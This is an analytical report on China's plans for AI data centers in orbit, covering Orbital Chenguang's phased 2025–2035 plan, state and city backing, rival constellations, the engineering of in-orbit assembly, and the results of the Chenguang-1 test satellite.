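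The conference also launched a professional committee for space computing, within an industry body set up by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT. The committee will work on research and standards but has no power to approve projects. Yang (2026) reported in the China Securities Journal article *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴* that some experts in Yizhuang warned there were still no satisfactory answers on cost, cooling, networking or the business model.

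### CASC's gigawatt and the 2030 date

China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) is the country's main space contractor and builds the Long March rockets. On 29 January 2026 it set out its aims for the five-year plan. According to CGTN (2026), the international arm of the state broadcaster, CASC intends to "plan and promote" four new fields in space: tourism, digital infrastructure, mining and traffic management. The digital part includes "gigawatt-level" infrastructure that would combine computing, storage and data transmission in orbit.

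The January statement gives no target year for reaching a gigawatt. The 2030 date comes from a separate CASC policy document of December 2025. The Star's *China plans space‑based AI data centres, challenging Musk's SpaceX ambitions* (2026), a Reuters story, describes that document's plan for an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, using solar-powered, gigawatt-class hubs. So 2030 is a company's target date for a working system. CASC may not expect a full gigawatt in orbit by then, since "gigawatt class" could also describe the design that the first hubs are meant to grow into.

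Reuters also reported that the December document presented space-based solar power combined with AI computing as a core pillar of the coming five-year plan. The plan the legislature approved in March does not give it that status in its main text on energy, satellites or computing. CASC published its hopes about six weeks before the final text, when a state company had good reason to press for its favorite projects.

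SpaceNews' *China eyes space resources, space tourism and on-orbit digital infrastructure* reads the January statement as broad strategic intent without confirmed funding or schedules. *China's space economy finds its centre of gravity*, from the law firm HFW, goes further and describes CASC's roadmap as translating the national plan into "2030 deliverables". The SpaceNews reading fits the evidence better because CASC uses the verbs "plan" and "promote" for the four fields, while a deliverable normally has a customer who has agreed to pay for it.

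CASC's interest still deserves more weight than a startup's because CASC has factories, launch sites and long experience of persuading ministries to pay for large projects. It is not among the named investors in Orbital Chenguang, though, and could become the company's supplier, partner or strongest domestic rival.

The national government has adopted neither of the two dates that news reports have attributed to China for a data center in orbit. Semafor wrote in April that China was reportedly aiming for 2035, which is Orbital Chenguang's date, and the Reuters story gave 2030, which is CASC's.

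### What the city of Beijing has done

The city of Beijing's support is more specific. At the conference of 27 November 2026, Guo Lantao, a deputy director of the city's science and technology commission, said that Beijing had listed the space data center among its key directions for 2026 to 2030. The list is part of a program to make Beijing, with neighboring Tianjin and Hebei, an international center for science and technology. Being on the list makes it easier for city departments to justify grants and for the city's investment funds to buy shares, as several funds did in May. The Beijing News did not mention a sum in its account.

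Guo, a city official, also called the space data center "national" information infrastructure, but only the national government can grant that status.

The municipal key laboratory that opened at the same conference had received approval in July 2026. Such laboratories help researchers attract staff and grants, but they usually lack the money to order a satellite constellation.

The city of Beijing has also backed a separate group. In early June, it approved a space computing innovation center led by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) and space computing companies, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026). The center opened on 29 June in Haidian, the city's university district. It combines a company with an alliance of universities, research institutes and businesses, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Space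 Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026). The alliance started with 108 "prospective" members, which suggests a looser commitment than the signed agreement that Orbital Chenguang's original partners have. The center also has a committee of 30 experts, 12 of them members of China's two national academies.

The center's research program covers chips designed for space, computing payloads, satellite platforms, AI models, cloud software and applications. Some of the results it presented on opening day came from work BUPT had started years before. Two new ground stations, in Beijing and Hefei, serve the Tiansuan constellation, which the university launched in 2021. By August 2026 Tiansuan had 16 satellites and seven ground stations, and more than 100 users had tried its computing service. Neither announcement about the center mentions Orbital Chenguang or the Astro-future Institute.

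At the April conference, the Yizhuang district published a list of technical problems for companies to solve, and organizers began preparing a "Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center", which has almost the same name as the one in Haidian. In late May a research institute registered in Yizhuang. Cislunar Space's *Beijing Yizhuang convenes space-computing symposium with BOE, Galaxy Space, LandSpace and others* (2026), a summary of Chinese press reports, lists its founders as a local technology park, the screen maker BOE, the memory chip maker CXMT, the satellite maker Galaxy Space, the rocket companies LandSpace and Galactic Energy, and a firm called Guanyu Xinsuan. The founders want to launch a demonstration satellite before 2028.

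Beijing is supporting at least three groups whose published research programs overlap. Haidian's center and Yizhuang's institute both plan to work on chips, and Yizhuang's institute and the Astro-future Institute's laboratory both plan to work on power supply and cooling. Cislunar Space describes a division of labor in which Haidian writes the algorithms and Yizhuang builds the satellites, but Haidian's center also plans to develop satellite platforms.

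### How officials and private companies work together

China opened satellites and rockets to private investors in 2014, but private space companies, even those with mostly private shareholders, still depend on the state at almost every stage. SASTIND must license their launches, and MIIT controls their radio frequencies. Government bodies own most of the launch sites and are often the companies' first large customers.

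National agencies have recently tried to make that dependence more useful to companies. CNSA's *Action Plan to Promote the High-Quality and Safe Development of Commercial Spaceflight* (2025) encourages local governments to prioritize new space companies in their areas. According to HKU's *China targets 2027 milestone for its commercial space sector development* (2026), the plan also includes a national development fund, shared use of state test facilities and access for private firms to national research projects. These measures apply to commercial space in general, so Orbital Chenguang may qualify for some of them but would have to compete with makers of rockets and ordinary satellites.

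Local governments supply much of the early money because a successful company brings a city jobs, tax revenue and suppliers, and helps the careers of the officials who attracted it. Hefei's rescue of NIO is a well-known example. Several cities often end up backing similar companies at once. National leaders accept some duplication as a way to find out which companies are good, but they worry about waste. Chapter 17 of the five-year plan promises lists of what local governments may and may not do to attract investment.

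Orbital Chenguang has dealt with most parts of this system, from city agencies and funds to state-owned banks. The rocket that launched its first satellite came from a commercial spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An early user of that satellite was the research institute of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and this is roughly the kind of use Li Qiang meant by "application scenarios". City officials helped create Orbital Chenguang and can help it grow, but its owners carry most of the risk and no ministry has promised to rescue it, so neither "private company" nor "state project" describes it well.

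### One national program or several local bids

These efforts can reasonably be seen as a coordinated program. CNSA published its action plan on 25 November 2025, and Beijing presented its space data center two days later. In April, officials from MIIT and SASTIND spoke at the same conference, made similar arguments and described a sequence of research, standards and applications. CASC's plan followed the same themes. HFW describes China's whole space sector as a centralized, integrated ecosystem, and the country has often built new industries by setting a national direction and letting cities and companies work out the details.

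The projects look much less coordinated. China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) reports that Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, plans thousands of satellites with a total of 1,000 POPS, the same figure the Shanghai Securities News gives for Orbital Chenguang's first constellation. EHangzhou, the city government's website, promotes the local project in *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). In May 2026 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and more than 100 partners launched a "Space Cloud" initiative, which has the same name as CASC's plan, according to CNIC (2026), a computing center at the academy. NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) lists further Chinese plans, including one from Shanghai.

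| Project | Lead organization | Satellites in orbit | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenguang | Astro-future Institute and Orbital Chenguang, Beijing | 1 | Gigawatt-scale computing by 2035 |
| Tiansuan | BUPT, Beijing | 16 | In-orbit computing and test services |
| Yizhuang institute | BOE, Galaxy Space, LandSpace and others, Beijing | None | Demonstration satellite before 2028 |
| Three-Body | Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | 12 | Thousands of satellites, 1,000 POPS |
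| Xingshu | Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan | None | 150 satellites, possibly 1,000 later |
| Gigawatt-level infrastructure | CASC | None announced | "Space Cloud" by 2030 |

The organizations also compete for status. Xinhua calls Tiansuan the world's first space computing constellation, Cislunar Space calls Three-Body the first whose satellites are fully linked to one another, and the city of Beijing says the Haidian center is the first of its kind in China. Publicity also has financial value. Shares in China Satellite, a listed company in the CASC group, rose by more than 8% on the day of Yizhuang's symposium in June.

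The groups do not agree on the purpose of space computing either. *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, a study in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' policy journal, concludes that its main value is not in replacing data centers on the ground. Orbital Chenguang's gigawatt stations make sense only if they can take over much of those data centers' work. Members of a single national program would probably have agreed on the purpose before choosing the size of their hardware.

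On present evidence, these projects are better described as local and corporate bids that fit a national priority, though the feasibility study could change that. China has been through something similar with satellite internet. CASC and another state contractor, CASIC, each began a constellation in the late 2010s. In 2021 the national government set up a state-owned company, China SatNet, to build a national network, which largely replaced the two earlier projects. Shanghai still backed a separate constellation, Qianfan, whose first satellites launched in 2024.

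A similar decision on computing would help the technology in China, but not necessarily Orbital Chenguang. The government could choose the company as a contractor, fold its work into a larger state company, or leave it to carry on with the city's support. The choice would matter to its banks, because lending to a supplier of a national program is much safer than lending to a competitor of one.

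## The construction plan from 2025 to 2035

Orbital Chenguang is following a ten-year plan that the Astro-future Institute and the city of Beijing presented on 27 November 2025. The plan starts with single test satellites and ends with data centers of about one gigawatt each, which spacecraft would assemble in orbit. 上海证券报 published the fullest account, and several English versions omit details or change a number.

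Orbital Chenguang plans to build a "centralized" (集中式) system in a dawn-dusk orbit, 700 to 800 kilometers up. Most other Chinese projects spread their computing over many small satellites. The Chengdu company ADA Space (国星宇航), for example, intends to link 2,800 of them, according to the People's Daily article *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026). Chips in a centralized station would be close together, so they could exchange data much faster than chips on separate satellites. This matters most for training large AI models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

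The system has three parts: the computing stations, relay satellites and a control network on the ground. The relay satellites would pass data between the stations and the ground, because a satellite at the stations' height stays in view of any one ground station for only about 15 minutes at a time. The control network would steer the stations, monitor their condition and assign them work.

### The three phases

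In the first phase, which runs to the end of 2027, the institute is supposed to solve the main problems of power and cooling, build a series of test satellites and complete a first constellation with a total of 200 kilowatts of power and 1,000 POPS of computing. The China Daily report *Institute to build space data centers* (Yang and Wang, 2025) also mentions data-relay satellites in this phase.

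This is a large target for a space project. The International Space Station's solar panels can supply roughly 200 kilowatts in full sunlight. ADA Space had about 50 POPS in orbit after it launched eight more satellites on 14 October 2026, according to 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026). Orbital Chenguang's constellation would have about 20 times as much if both companies count in the same number format.

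The constellation's planned computing capacity is tiny compared with capacity on the ground. The Beijing Daily reported in *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026) that Beijing added 22,000 petaflops of AI computing in the first half of 2026. That is 22 times the target for the whole constellation, even before adjusting for the difference in formats.

The slogan for this phase is *tianshu tiansuan*, "space data, space computing". It contrasts with the usual practice, *tianshu disuan* (天数地算), "space data, ground computing", in which a satellite takes a picture and sends it to Earth for analysis. This often takes hours, which a computing satellite could cut to minutes.

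The institute seems unlikely to meet the 2027 target. At the November 2026 conference, Zhang Shancong said the coming year's work would include a second-generation test satellite, more research on power, cooling and assembly, and a move toward "small-scale demonstration". Neither the Beijing News nor the Beijing Youth Daily mentioned the 200 kilowatts, the 1,000 POPS or a launch date for the constellation. The institute may just not have repeated its targets that day. But it had only 13 months left, and a constellation due by the end of 2027 would normally have been in production already.

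The second phase, from 2028 to 2030, is for cutting costs, building a second constellation and learning to assemble structures in orbit. Its slogan is *dishu tiansuan*, "ground data, space computing". In *Beijing's new frontier for AI computing is 800 kilometers above Earth*, Chen explains that this means the data "remain on the ground" while the computing happens in space. That cannot be literally true, because users would have to send their data to orbit first.

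Reports differ on the cost goal for this phase. 上海证券报 mentions only lower construction and operating costs, while Yang and Wang say the aim is costs comparable to those of a data center on the ground. The second goal is much more ambitious, because a company could halve the cost of computing in orbit and still spend far more than it would on the ground.

The Chinese account also gives no size for the second constellation. Tang puts it at 400,000 petaflops by 2030 and describes this as equal to all the data centers in China in November 2025. The industry ministry's figure for AI computing four months later was nearly five times as large, so the comparison was probably out of date or used a different measure. If the second constellation used as much power per operation as the first, 400,000 petaflops would take about 80 megawatts, and the institute would have to multiply its power in orbit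 by 400 in three years.

In the third phase, from 2031 to 2035, factories would mass-produce satellites, rockets would launch them in large numbers, and the satellites would dock with one another to form the big stations. The slogan is *tianji zhusuan* (天基主算), roughly "space-based main computing", meaning that most computing would happen in orbit and data centers on the ground would play the supporting role. 上海证券报 words this more carefully, saying that the finished stations are meant to "support" this arrangement in the future. The plan therefore doesn't promise that most computing will happen in orbit by 2035.

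He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, used the same three slogans as Orbital Chenguang in the People's Daily to describe where the whole Chinese field is heading. Their appearance in another project's publicity is therefore not evidence that the project has joined Orbital Chenguang's.

Tang opens by reporting that the institute will build China's first space computing center "within the next five years", but later gives 2035 as the completion date. Only the two constellations are due within five years. To go from 200 kilowatts at the end of 2027 to a single gigawatt at the end of 2035, the institute would have to nearly triple its power in orbit every year for eight years.

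### One gigawatt or sixteen

Press reports of the finished system's power range from just over one gigawatt to sixteen. Most of the disagreement comes from two neighboring phrases in the Chinese account. The first describes a system with more than a gigawatt of power (超过GW功率). The second describes "several" (多座) data centers of about one gigawatt each, with room for a million-card cluster (a card is a circuit board that carries an AI chip). The two phrases are consistent, since several gigawatts is more than one.

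English-language reports often kept only the first phrase. Xinhua's *Beijing to build space data center 700-800 km above Earth* (2025), which drew on Science and Technology Daily, described one system "exceeding the gigawatt level" and did not give the power of each center. CGTN (2025) changed this to "exceeding 1 gigawatt", which reads like the size of the entire project. Both reports also described "millions" of cards or units in each center, but the Chinese term (百万卡级别) means on the order of one million. One million is more plausible because a powerful AI chip uses roughly a kilowatt, and three million cards sharing the same gigawatt would get only about 330 watts each.

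The number sixteen goes back to China Daily. Yang and Wang's *Beijing institute plans to build space data centers* (2025), published on the newspaper's website on the evening of the conference, reported that the institute planned 16 centers with an estimated total of 16 gigawatts. The print edition repeated the figures the next morning. They may well have come from the institute, whose director the reporters quoted, but the account in 上海证券报 gives the number of centers only as "several". China in Space later wrote of a "sixteen-spacecraft constellation" without giving a source, probably meaning the same sixteen and counting each data center as one spacecraft.

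SpaceNews inferred that the project would take thousands of satellites. This is consistent with the plan for sixteen centers, each of which would consist of many satellites docked together. For instance, five thousand satellites of 200 kilowatts each would add up to one gigawatt.

The planning text, as 上海证券报 reported it, is best read as describing several centers of about one gigawatt each, built from a much larger number of satellites. There could be 16 centers, but that number is not a fixed target. The difference could make estimates of launches or cost wrong by a factor of 16.

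The largest AI data center operating on the ground in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in the United States, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power (the power its computers use, excluding cooling equipment), according to the research group Epoch AI in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It is unclear from the Chinese reports whether their gigawatt is for the computers alone or for the whole station. Either way, one planned center would be about the size of Colossus 2, and sixteen would equal about 17 of them. The first constellation's 200 kilowatts would be about 1/4,700 of Colossus 2's IT power.

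### Assembly in orbit

No rocket could carry a gigawatt station in one piece, even folded. Chen estimates that cooling a large cluster of AI chips would require structures of tens of thousands of square meters, far larger than spacecraft can now unfold. The institute therefore plans to use a standard module. Chenguang-1 is meant to be the first version, and later ones would dock to form a growing station, according to Tang.

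With a modular design, a factory can make many copies of the same module, the station can start work before it is complete, and a broken module need not disable the others. The closest existing examples are much smaller.

The International Space Station, the largest structure assembled in space, is 109 meters long and weighs about 420 tonnes. Its main construction lasted from 1998 to 2011 and required more than 40 assembly flights and about 160 spacewalks. One planned data center would have some 5,000 times the station's electrical power. In 2021 and 2022, China launched and joined the three main modules of its Tiangong station, which together weigh nearly 70 tonnes.

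Docking is the part of the plan that engineers have the most experience with. An arriving spacecraft has to match the station's orbit, align with it and make contact at a few centimeters a second, and Chinese cargo ships do this at Tiangong without a pilot. The data center would need dockings far more often. If each module supplied one megawatt, five times the power of the International Space Station, a one-gigawatt center would need 1,000 modules, or almost four dockings a week throughout the five years of the third phase. Building sixteen centers in the same five years would take about 60 dockings a week.

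Each docking would also disturb the station. A wide, light structure bends, so a small bump can leave it swaying for a long time. Each new module would also shift the station's center of mass and slightly change how it moves, and the control system would have to adjust while keeping the panels pointed at the Sun.

Robots would have to do most of the building, because a data center would normally have no crew. Both space stations have robotic arms that can move large pieces, but astronauts have done much of the finer work, such as connecting cables and fixing jammed parts. In 2007 the American Orbital Express mission showed that two uncrewed satellites could dock, transfer fuel, and swap a battery and a computer. NASA later tried to develop a more capable robotic servicing and assembly mission, OSAM-1, but canceled it in 2024 after delays and rising costs. Chinese researchers are designing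 a repair craft with extra arms, called NEZHA, which Zheng Wen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described in the CCTV report *中国科学家为何要把算力“打”上天？* (2026).

Connecting the modules electrically may be harder than docking them. Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so passing one megawatt through a joint at 270 volts, the voltage Chenguang-1 uses, takes about 3,700 amps. That requires very thick conductors, and any poor contact would get dangerously hot. A higher voltage would reduce the current but make sparks between exposed parts more likely, because the gas at this altitude is thin and electrically charged. Engineers would need connectors that a robot can join and that keep working through years of heating and cooling.

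Moving coolant between modules would be at least as difficult. Removing one megawatt of heat takes about 12 liters of water a second if the water warms by 20 degrees Celsius. If the radiators and chips were on different modules, all of that water would have to cross a joint and come back. Each joint would need seals that do not leak in a vacuum, and valves to shut off a section if a small piece of debris punctured it.

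Existing spacecraft show that this is possible on a small scale. Chinese cargo ships have pumped fuel through docking connectors since 2017, and the International Space Station sends ammonia coolant through rotating joints to its radiators. But coolant has to flow continuously, unlike fuel, which is transferred briefly. The station's system can handle about 70 kilowatts, and astronauts have had to repair it. When a pump failed in 2010, they made three spacewalks to replace it, and ammonia leaked from a connector while they worked.

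The institute could avoid much of this by giving every module its own solar panels and radiators, so that only data crossed the joints. This design would be safer, but it would also weaken the case for docking, since satellites flying close together could exchange data by laser without touching. The published accounts do not specify which design the institute prefers.

Some Chinese researchers have even larger structures in mind. In the CCTV report, Zheng imagined a computing spacecraft 4,000 meters on each side, about 37 times the length of the International Space Station. Zheng was not describing Orbital Chenguang's plan and gave no date.

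### Milestones to check

The table lists results that an outsider could confirm from launch records, company announcements or published prices. The plan's dates cover whole phases, so each deadline is the last day of its phase unless the institute has given a more exact date. The docking test is an inference from the plan's aim of mastering assembly by 2030.

| Deadline | What should exist | Position in early December 2026 |
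|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Chenguang-1 in orbit | Done on 24 July 2026, some months late |
| During 2027 | Progress on a second-generation test satellite | In development, with no published launch date |
| End of 2027 | Data-relay satellites in orbit (Yang and Wang) | None reported |
| End of 2027 | First constellation, with 200 kW and 1,000 POPS in total | One test satellite, with a peak of 6 kW and 25 POPS |
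| End of 2030 | Two computing modules docked in orbit, sharing power or coolant if the design requires it | Research stage |
| End of 2030 | Second constellation serving users on the ground; 400,000 petaflops (Tang only) | Not started, as far as is known |
| End of 2030 | Costs comparable to the ground (Yang and Wang only) | No published price for computing in orbit |
| 2031 onward | Mass production of satellites for the large stations | No orders reported |
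| End of 2035 | Several centers of about 1 GW each; 16 according to Yang and Wang | No detailed design published |

A successful docking test would be the best early sign that the 2035 target is realistic. Orbital Chenguang could build both constellations from ordinary separate satellites, as ADA Space is doing, without having a way to join them into a gigawatt station. If two modules have not docked by the end of 2030, the company would have to develop the docking method while mass-producing the parts.

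## What the first test satellite has shown

Chenguang-1 has shown that a 400-kilogram satellite can carry a commercial AI server into orbit and run AI models on it. The Astro-future Institute reports that the satellite's power, cooling and computing systems all passed their tests, but it has not published the measurements. Chenguang-1's peak power is 6 kilowatts, 3% of what the plan sets for the first constellation by the end of 2027.

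### Launch and orbit

Chenguang-1 was due to launch in late 2025 or early 2026, and some reports before the launch wrongly suggested that the project might already have lost it. A Kinetica-1 rocket carried it and four other satellites into orbit from the Jiuquan launch site at 7:33 a.m. on 24 July 2026, according to the Science and Technology Daily report *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功* (付, 2026). In November the Beijing News called Chenguang-1 the project's first test satellite and gave its serial number as 01, so it does not appear to be a replacement for an earlier one.

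Chenguang-1 may appear in launch records under another name. A Xinhua photo caption in 上观新闻's *太空多了颗“上海芯”！力箭一号“一箭五星”发射成功，国产GPU算力入轨* (2026) calls the main satellite on the flight Tianyi-48. Tianyi (天仪) is the Chinese name of Spacety, the company that built Chenguang-1, so both names very probably refer to the same spacecraft. 付 credits Orbital Chenguang with the overall design, while the Beijing Daily credits the institute. The difference may not matter much, since Zhang Shancong runs both.

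The Beijing Daily reports that the satellite is in a dawn-dusk orbit a little over 700 kilometers up, which is consistent with the launch time. A rocket bound for a dawn-dusk orbit has to leave near local sunrise or sunset, when the launch site passes under the path of the orbit. Jiuquan is so far west that 7:33 Beijing time is about 6:15 there by the Sun.

If the rocket flew south, as rockets from Jiuquan usually do for such orbits, the season of short passes through the Earth's shadow lasts from about May to early August, and Chenguang-1 arrived near the end of it. The tests up to November would have taken place almost entirely in sunlight, which puts little strain on the batteries and keeps temperatures steady. The satellite would not go through a full shadow season until the middle of 2027.

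### The design

Chenguang-1 carries a server with eight processor cards rated at a combined 25,000 TOPS in the INT4 format, or about 3,100 per card. The server is a Chinese commercial product with added radiation protection, according to 快科技's *国产25P算力服务器成功上天！北京太空数据中心关键技术验证通过* (2026). Cheng Bin, an assistant professor of aerospace at Tsinghua University, told the Beijing Daily that it had far fewer cards than the thousands in a data center on the ground, but could run common AI models smoothly and was clearly better than the computers on earlier satellites.

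On launch day, 快科技 gave the rating as 25 PFlops and did not mention INT4. On many AI chips, speed doubles each time the length of the numbers halves. If that holds for this server, a reader who compared the 25 PFlops with a ground data center's 16-bit rating would overestimate the satellite's relative computing power by a factor of four.

The solar panels use lenses to focus sunlight onto the cells. This means they need less of the expensive cell material than flat panels, but they have to point at the Sun more accurately. NASA flew a similar design on its Deep Space 1 probe in 1998.

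The panels feed a main power line, or bus, at 270 volts. Carrying 6 kilowatts takes about 22 amps at that voltage, but it would take 214 at the 28 volts common on small satellites. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so the same cable would lose about 93 times as much at 28 volts, and engineers would have to make it much thicker and heavier.

Zhang told the Beijing News that no other spacecraft in orbit runs its main power line at such a high voltage. This is plausible, since the International Space Station's panels work at about 160 volts, and the experimental array that generated 300 volts on the small Japanese satellite Horyu-2 in 2012 did not supply its main power line. Several months at 270 volts without a damaging spark would be a useful result for larger stations.

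A liquid carries the server's heat to a flexible radiator that contains graphene, a form of carbon that conducts heat well. The radiator folds up for launch and weighs less than a rigid panel. 快科技 reports that the system can handle a peak of 6,000 watts of heat. Zhang says the radiator sheds 500 watts per square meter, so it would need about 12 square meters of radiating surface at full power. The heat shed per square meter depends on the radiator's temperature, which the published accounts do not give.

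The satellite also has a laser communication terminal, an electric thruster and a small camera for photographing the Earth. Consortium members supplied much of this equipment.

### Results up to late November

On 10 November the institute announced that an outside organization had evaluated the test results and passed them. By then the satellite had been in orbit for more than three months, and 快科技 described it as stable. The article does not name the evaluator or give the criteria for passing.

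At the conference on 27 November, the institute announced that it had finished testing the satellite's main systems and would next offer it as a test service. Users had already run four specialized AI models and two general ones on board. The work included inference (using a trained model to answer requests), some training, and tests of communication with the ground.

The Beijing News names three of these users: China Mobile's research institute, Zhongke Tianta (中科天塔) and Spacety. Spacety built the satellite, and Zhongke Tianta is a core member of the consortium, according to *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空* (李, 2026). Their use shows that the server works, but it is weak evidence of demand from outside the project.

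Zhongke Tianta's model is the best documented of the six. It is a reduced version of the company's Huashan model for spacecraft operations. It monitors Chenguang-1's health by looking for faults in the satellite's own data, and it is supposed to keep training on that data in orbit. The task suits a computer in space because the data is already on board, but it is much smaller than training a large general model.

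The published accounts do not give the model sizes or the length of the training runs. The INT4 rating does not indicate training speed either, because training normally needs higher-precision numbers.

The Beijing Youth Daily reports that companies and researchers across China can now apply to use the satellite's computing, electricity, cooling and control systems, and can test their own equipment in orbit. Because the satellite is already in space, the offer to test equipment presumably covers software and the equipment on board, or hardware that will fly on later satellites.

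The same article reports that Beijing has two such test platforms in orbit, which together have run ten models and opened to more than 100 users. The other platform is presumably Tiansuan, which according to Xinhua already had more than 100 users in August, before Chenguang-1 opened. Chenguang-1's share of those users could therefore be as small as the handful of organizations that ran its six models.

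### The missing measurements

In July the institute promised to publish test results in due course, and its team planned to collect data on power, cooling and computing. No measured data had appeared by early December. A People's Daily report, carried by a Hangzhou news site on 5 December, repeats the list of completed tests without adding any numbers.

The most important missing figure is continuous power, because a data center's revenue depends on its average power. A satellite can draw on its battery to reach 6 kilowatts for a few minutes and still average much less over a day.

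The same goes for cooling. If 6 kilowatts of heat spread evenly through a 400-kilogram satellite and none escaped, the satellite would warm by about one degree Celsius a minute. A ten-minute run could therefore succeed with a poor radiator, although the server would heat up faster than the rest of the satellite. To show that the radiator works as Zhang describes, the institute would have to publish the heat load, the radiator's area, and temperatures from a run long enough for them to stop rising.

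Error rates and uptime would show how well the server withstands radiation. A fast particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory, which may cause a wrong answer or a crash. Operators can usually restart the computer, so they could fairly call a satellite stable even if its server crashed every day. A customer would want to know how many hours a month the server was available and how often it had to repeat its work.

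Degradation takes longer to measure. Boeing learned this with the first communications satellites in its 702 series, launched from 1999, which used reflectors to direct extra sunlight onto their solar panels. They lost power faster than expected because a thin film fogged the reflectors. Chenguang-1 uses lenses instead, but four months is too short to rule out a similar problem.

A young company has commercial reasons to keep such data private, so their absence does not suggest a failure. Another Chinese company has published more, however. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested the satellites that ADA Space launched in October. 钛媒体's *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026) reports that one of them trained Qwen3-32B, a general language model from Alibaba, continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds while the model's error fell steadily. That satellite is nominally rated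 at 32 PFlops in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format.

The academy is not neutral, because it reports to the industry ministry, which wants the field to grow. But it did at least publicly attach its name to the test and state the duration and number format. If Chenguang-1 runs half as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 4-bit numbers, ADA Space's satellite has about two and a half times its computing power.

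### From one satellite to the targets

The table shows how many copies of Chenguang-1 each target would require if every copy ran at its peak all the time.

| Target | Copies of Chenguang-1 | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|
| First constellation: 200 kW by the end of 2027 | about 33 | 13 tonnes |
| First constellation: 1,000 POPS by the end of 2027 | 40, if the target is also in INT4 | 16 tonnes |
| One data center of 1 GW by the end of 2035 | about 167,000 | 67,000 tonnes |
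| Sixteen data centers of 1 GW each | about 2.7 million | 1.1 million tonnes |

The plan's two targets for 2027 allow 200 watts for each POPS, close to the 240 that Chenguang-1 uses. If the target of 1,000 POPS counted 8-bit operations, meeting it would probably take about 80 copies of Chenguang-1, which would use 480 kilowatts, far more than the plan allows. The target therefore probably counts 4-bit operations (INT4), unless the planners expect much more efficient chips within a year.

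Copying the satellite 40 times would be difficult but feasible. The copies would have a combined mass of 16 tonnes, about as much as the Kinetica-1 rocket has put into orbit in its entire history. Hu and Song (2026), in *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing*, count 15 launches since July 2022, carrying 110 satellites with a total mass of just over 16 tonnes. Orbital Chenguang would have to launch that much mass in 13 months, using satellites almost three times as heavy as the average one Kinetica-1 has carried.

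The mass in the gigawatt rows is calculated from Chenguang-1's specific power, its watts of electrical power per kilogram of satellite. Chenguang-1 generates 6 kilowatts from 400 kilograms, or 15 watts per kilogram. At that rate, a gigawatt would require about 67,000 tonnes of satellite, about 160 times the mass of the International Space Station.

Nobody plans to build 167,000 copies of Chenguang-1, so these rows are not a forecast. A larger spacecraft should do better per kilogram, because a satellite with ten times the power does not need ten times as many control computers, star sensors, thrusters and radios. Chenguang-1 also carries a camera and probably has generous safety margins, as test satellites usually do.

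But a big station also has to carry the weight of stiffening beams, joints between its modules, and long cables and coolant pipes that a small satellite can do without. Even if the engineers raised the specific power to 100 watts per kilogram, nearly seven times Chenguang-1's, a one-gigawatt station would weigh 10,000 tonnes, about 24 times as much as the International Space Station.

Chenguang-1's server is closer to what the plan needs than the rest of the satellite is. The satellite has 750 watts for each of its eight cards, not far below the roughly 1,000 planned for the gigawatt stations, so the processors would not have to change much. The institute still needs lighter equipment for supplying power and removing heat, in enormous quantities.

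### Three-Body and Tiansuan

Several Chinese groups had computers in orbit before Orbital Chenguang did. Organizations in Beijing alone operate or helped develop 39 satellites with AI computing on board, according to a city official quoted in the Beijing Youth Daily. Three of the four other satellites launched with Chenguang-1 also carried AI computing equipment, according to *力箭一号遥十五“一箭5星”，搭载智算载荷的卫星入轨* (宋, 2026) in the business outlet Yicai.

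Zhejiang Lab put the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body constellation into orbit in May 2025. The most powerful of them can perform 744 trillion operations per second, and all 12 together can perform 5,000 trillion, according to 虎嗅's *中国正在把一座“数据中心”拆开送上太空* (2026). Chenguang-1's stated computing power is about 34 times that of the most powerful Three-Body satellite and five times that of all 12 together. This advantage would be about half as large if Zhejiang Lab's figures are for 8-bit operations.

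Three-Body is ahead in getting satellites to work together. By February 2026 the team had linked six satellites and was managing their computing, storage and communications with one operating system. EHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) reports that the constellation was running ten AI models after almost nine months of tests. One model classifies gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant explosions, and cuts the data sent to the ground each day from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes.

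ADA Space built these 12 satellites and also counts them as the first group of its own constellation, so it is easy to count them twice when adding up Chinese computing power in orbit. China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026) reports that the company used them to run another version of Qwen3 and had announced this by January 2026. Chenguang-1's two general models were therefore not the first in orbit.

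Tiansuan is a better comparison for the new test service. Xinhua reports that more than 60 institutions have used the constellation for tests in orbit. A user submits a task, and the system places it on a satellite, runs it, monitors it and returns the result.

Much of Tiansuan's work has been on software. Satellite makers have traditionally written programs for one spacecraft and fixed its tasks before launch. Tiansuan's engineers package programs in containers, bundles that hold everything a program needs to run, so they can update a program in orbit or move it to different hardware. They have also updated AI models by sending up only the parts that changed, which saves time on a slow radio link.

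虎嗅 argues that running one computation on one satellite is much easier than getting dozens or hundreds to work together reliably over a long period. By that standard, Chenguang-1 is a strong single satellite, but others have already started building networks. Its main contribution is its power supply and cooling, because a gigawatt station depends on both and neither Three-Body nor Tiansuan set out to test them at this scale.

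### What the second satellite would have to prove

The institute has not published the size of the second-generation test satellite it plans to work on in 2027. Another 6-kilowatt satellite would add little. For ten satellites to reach 200 kilowatts, each would need 20 kilowatts and, at Zhang's figure for the radiator, about 40 square meters of radiating surface.

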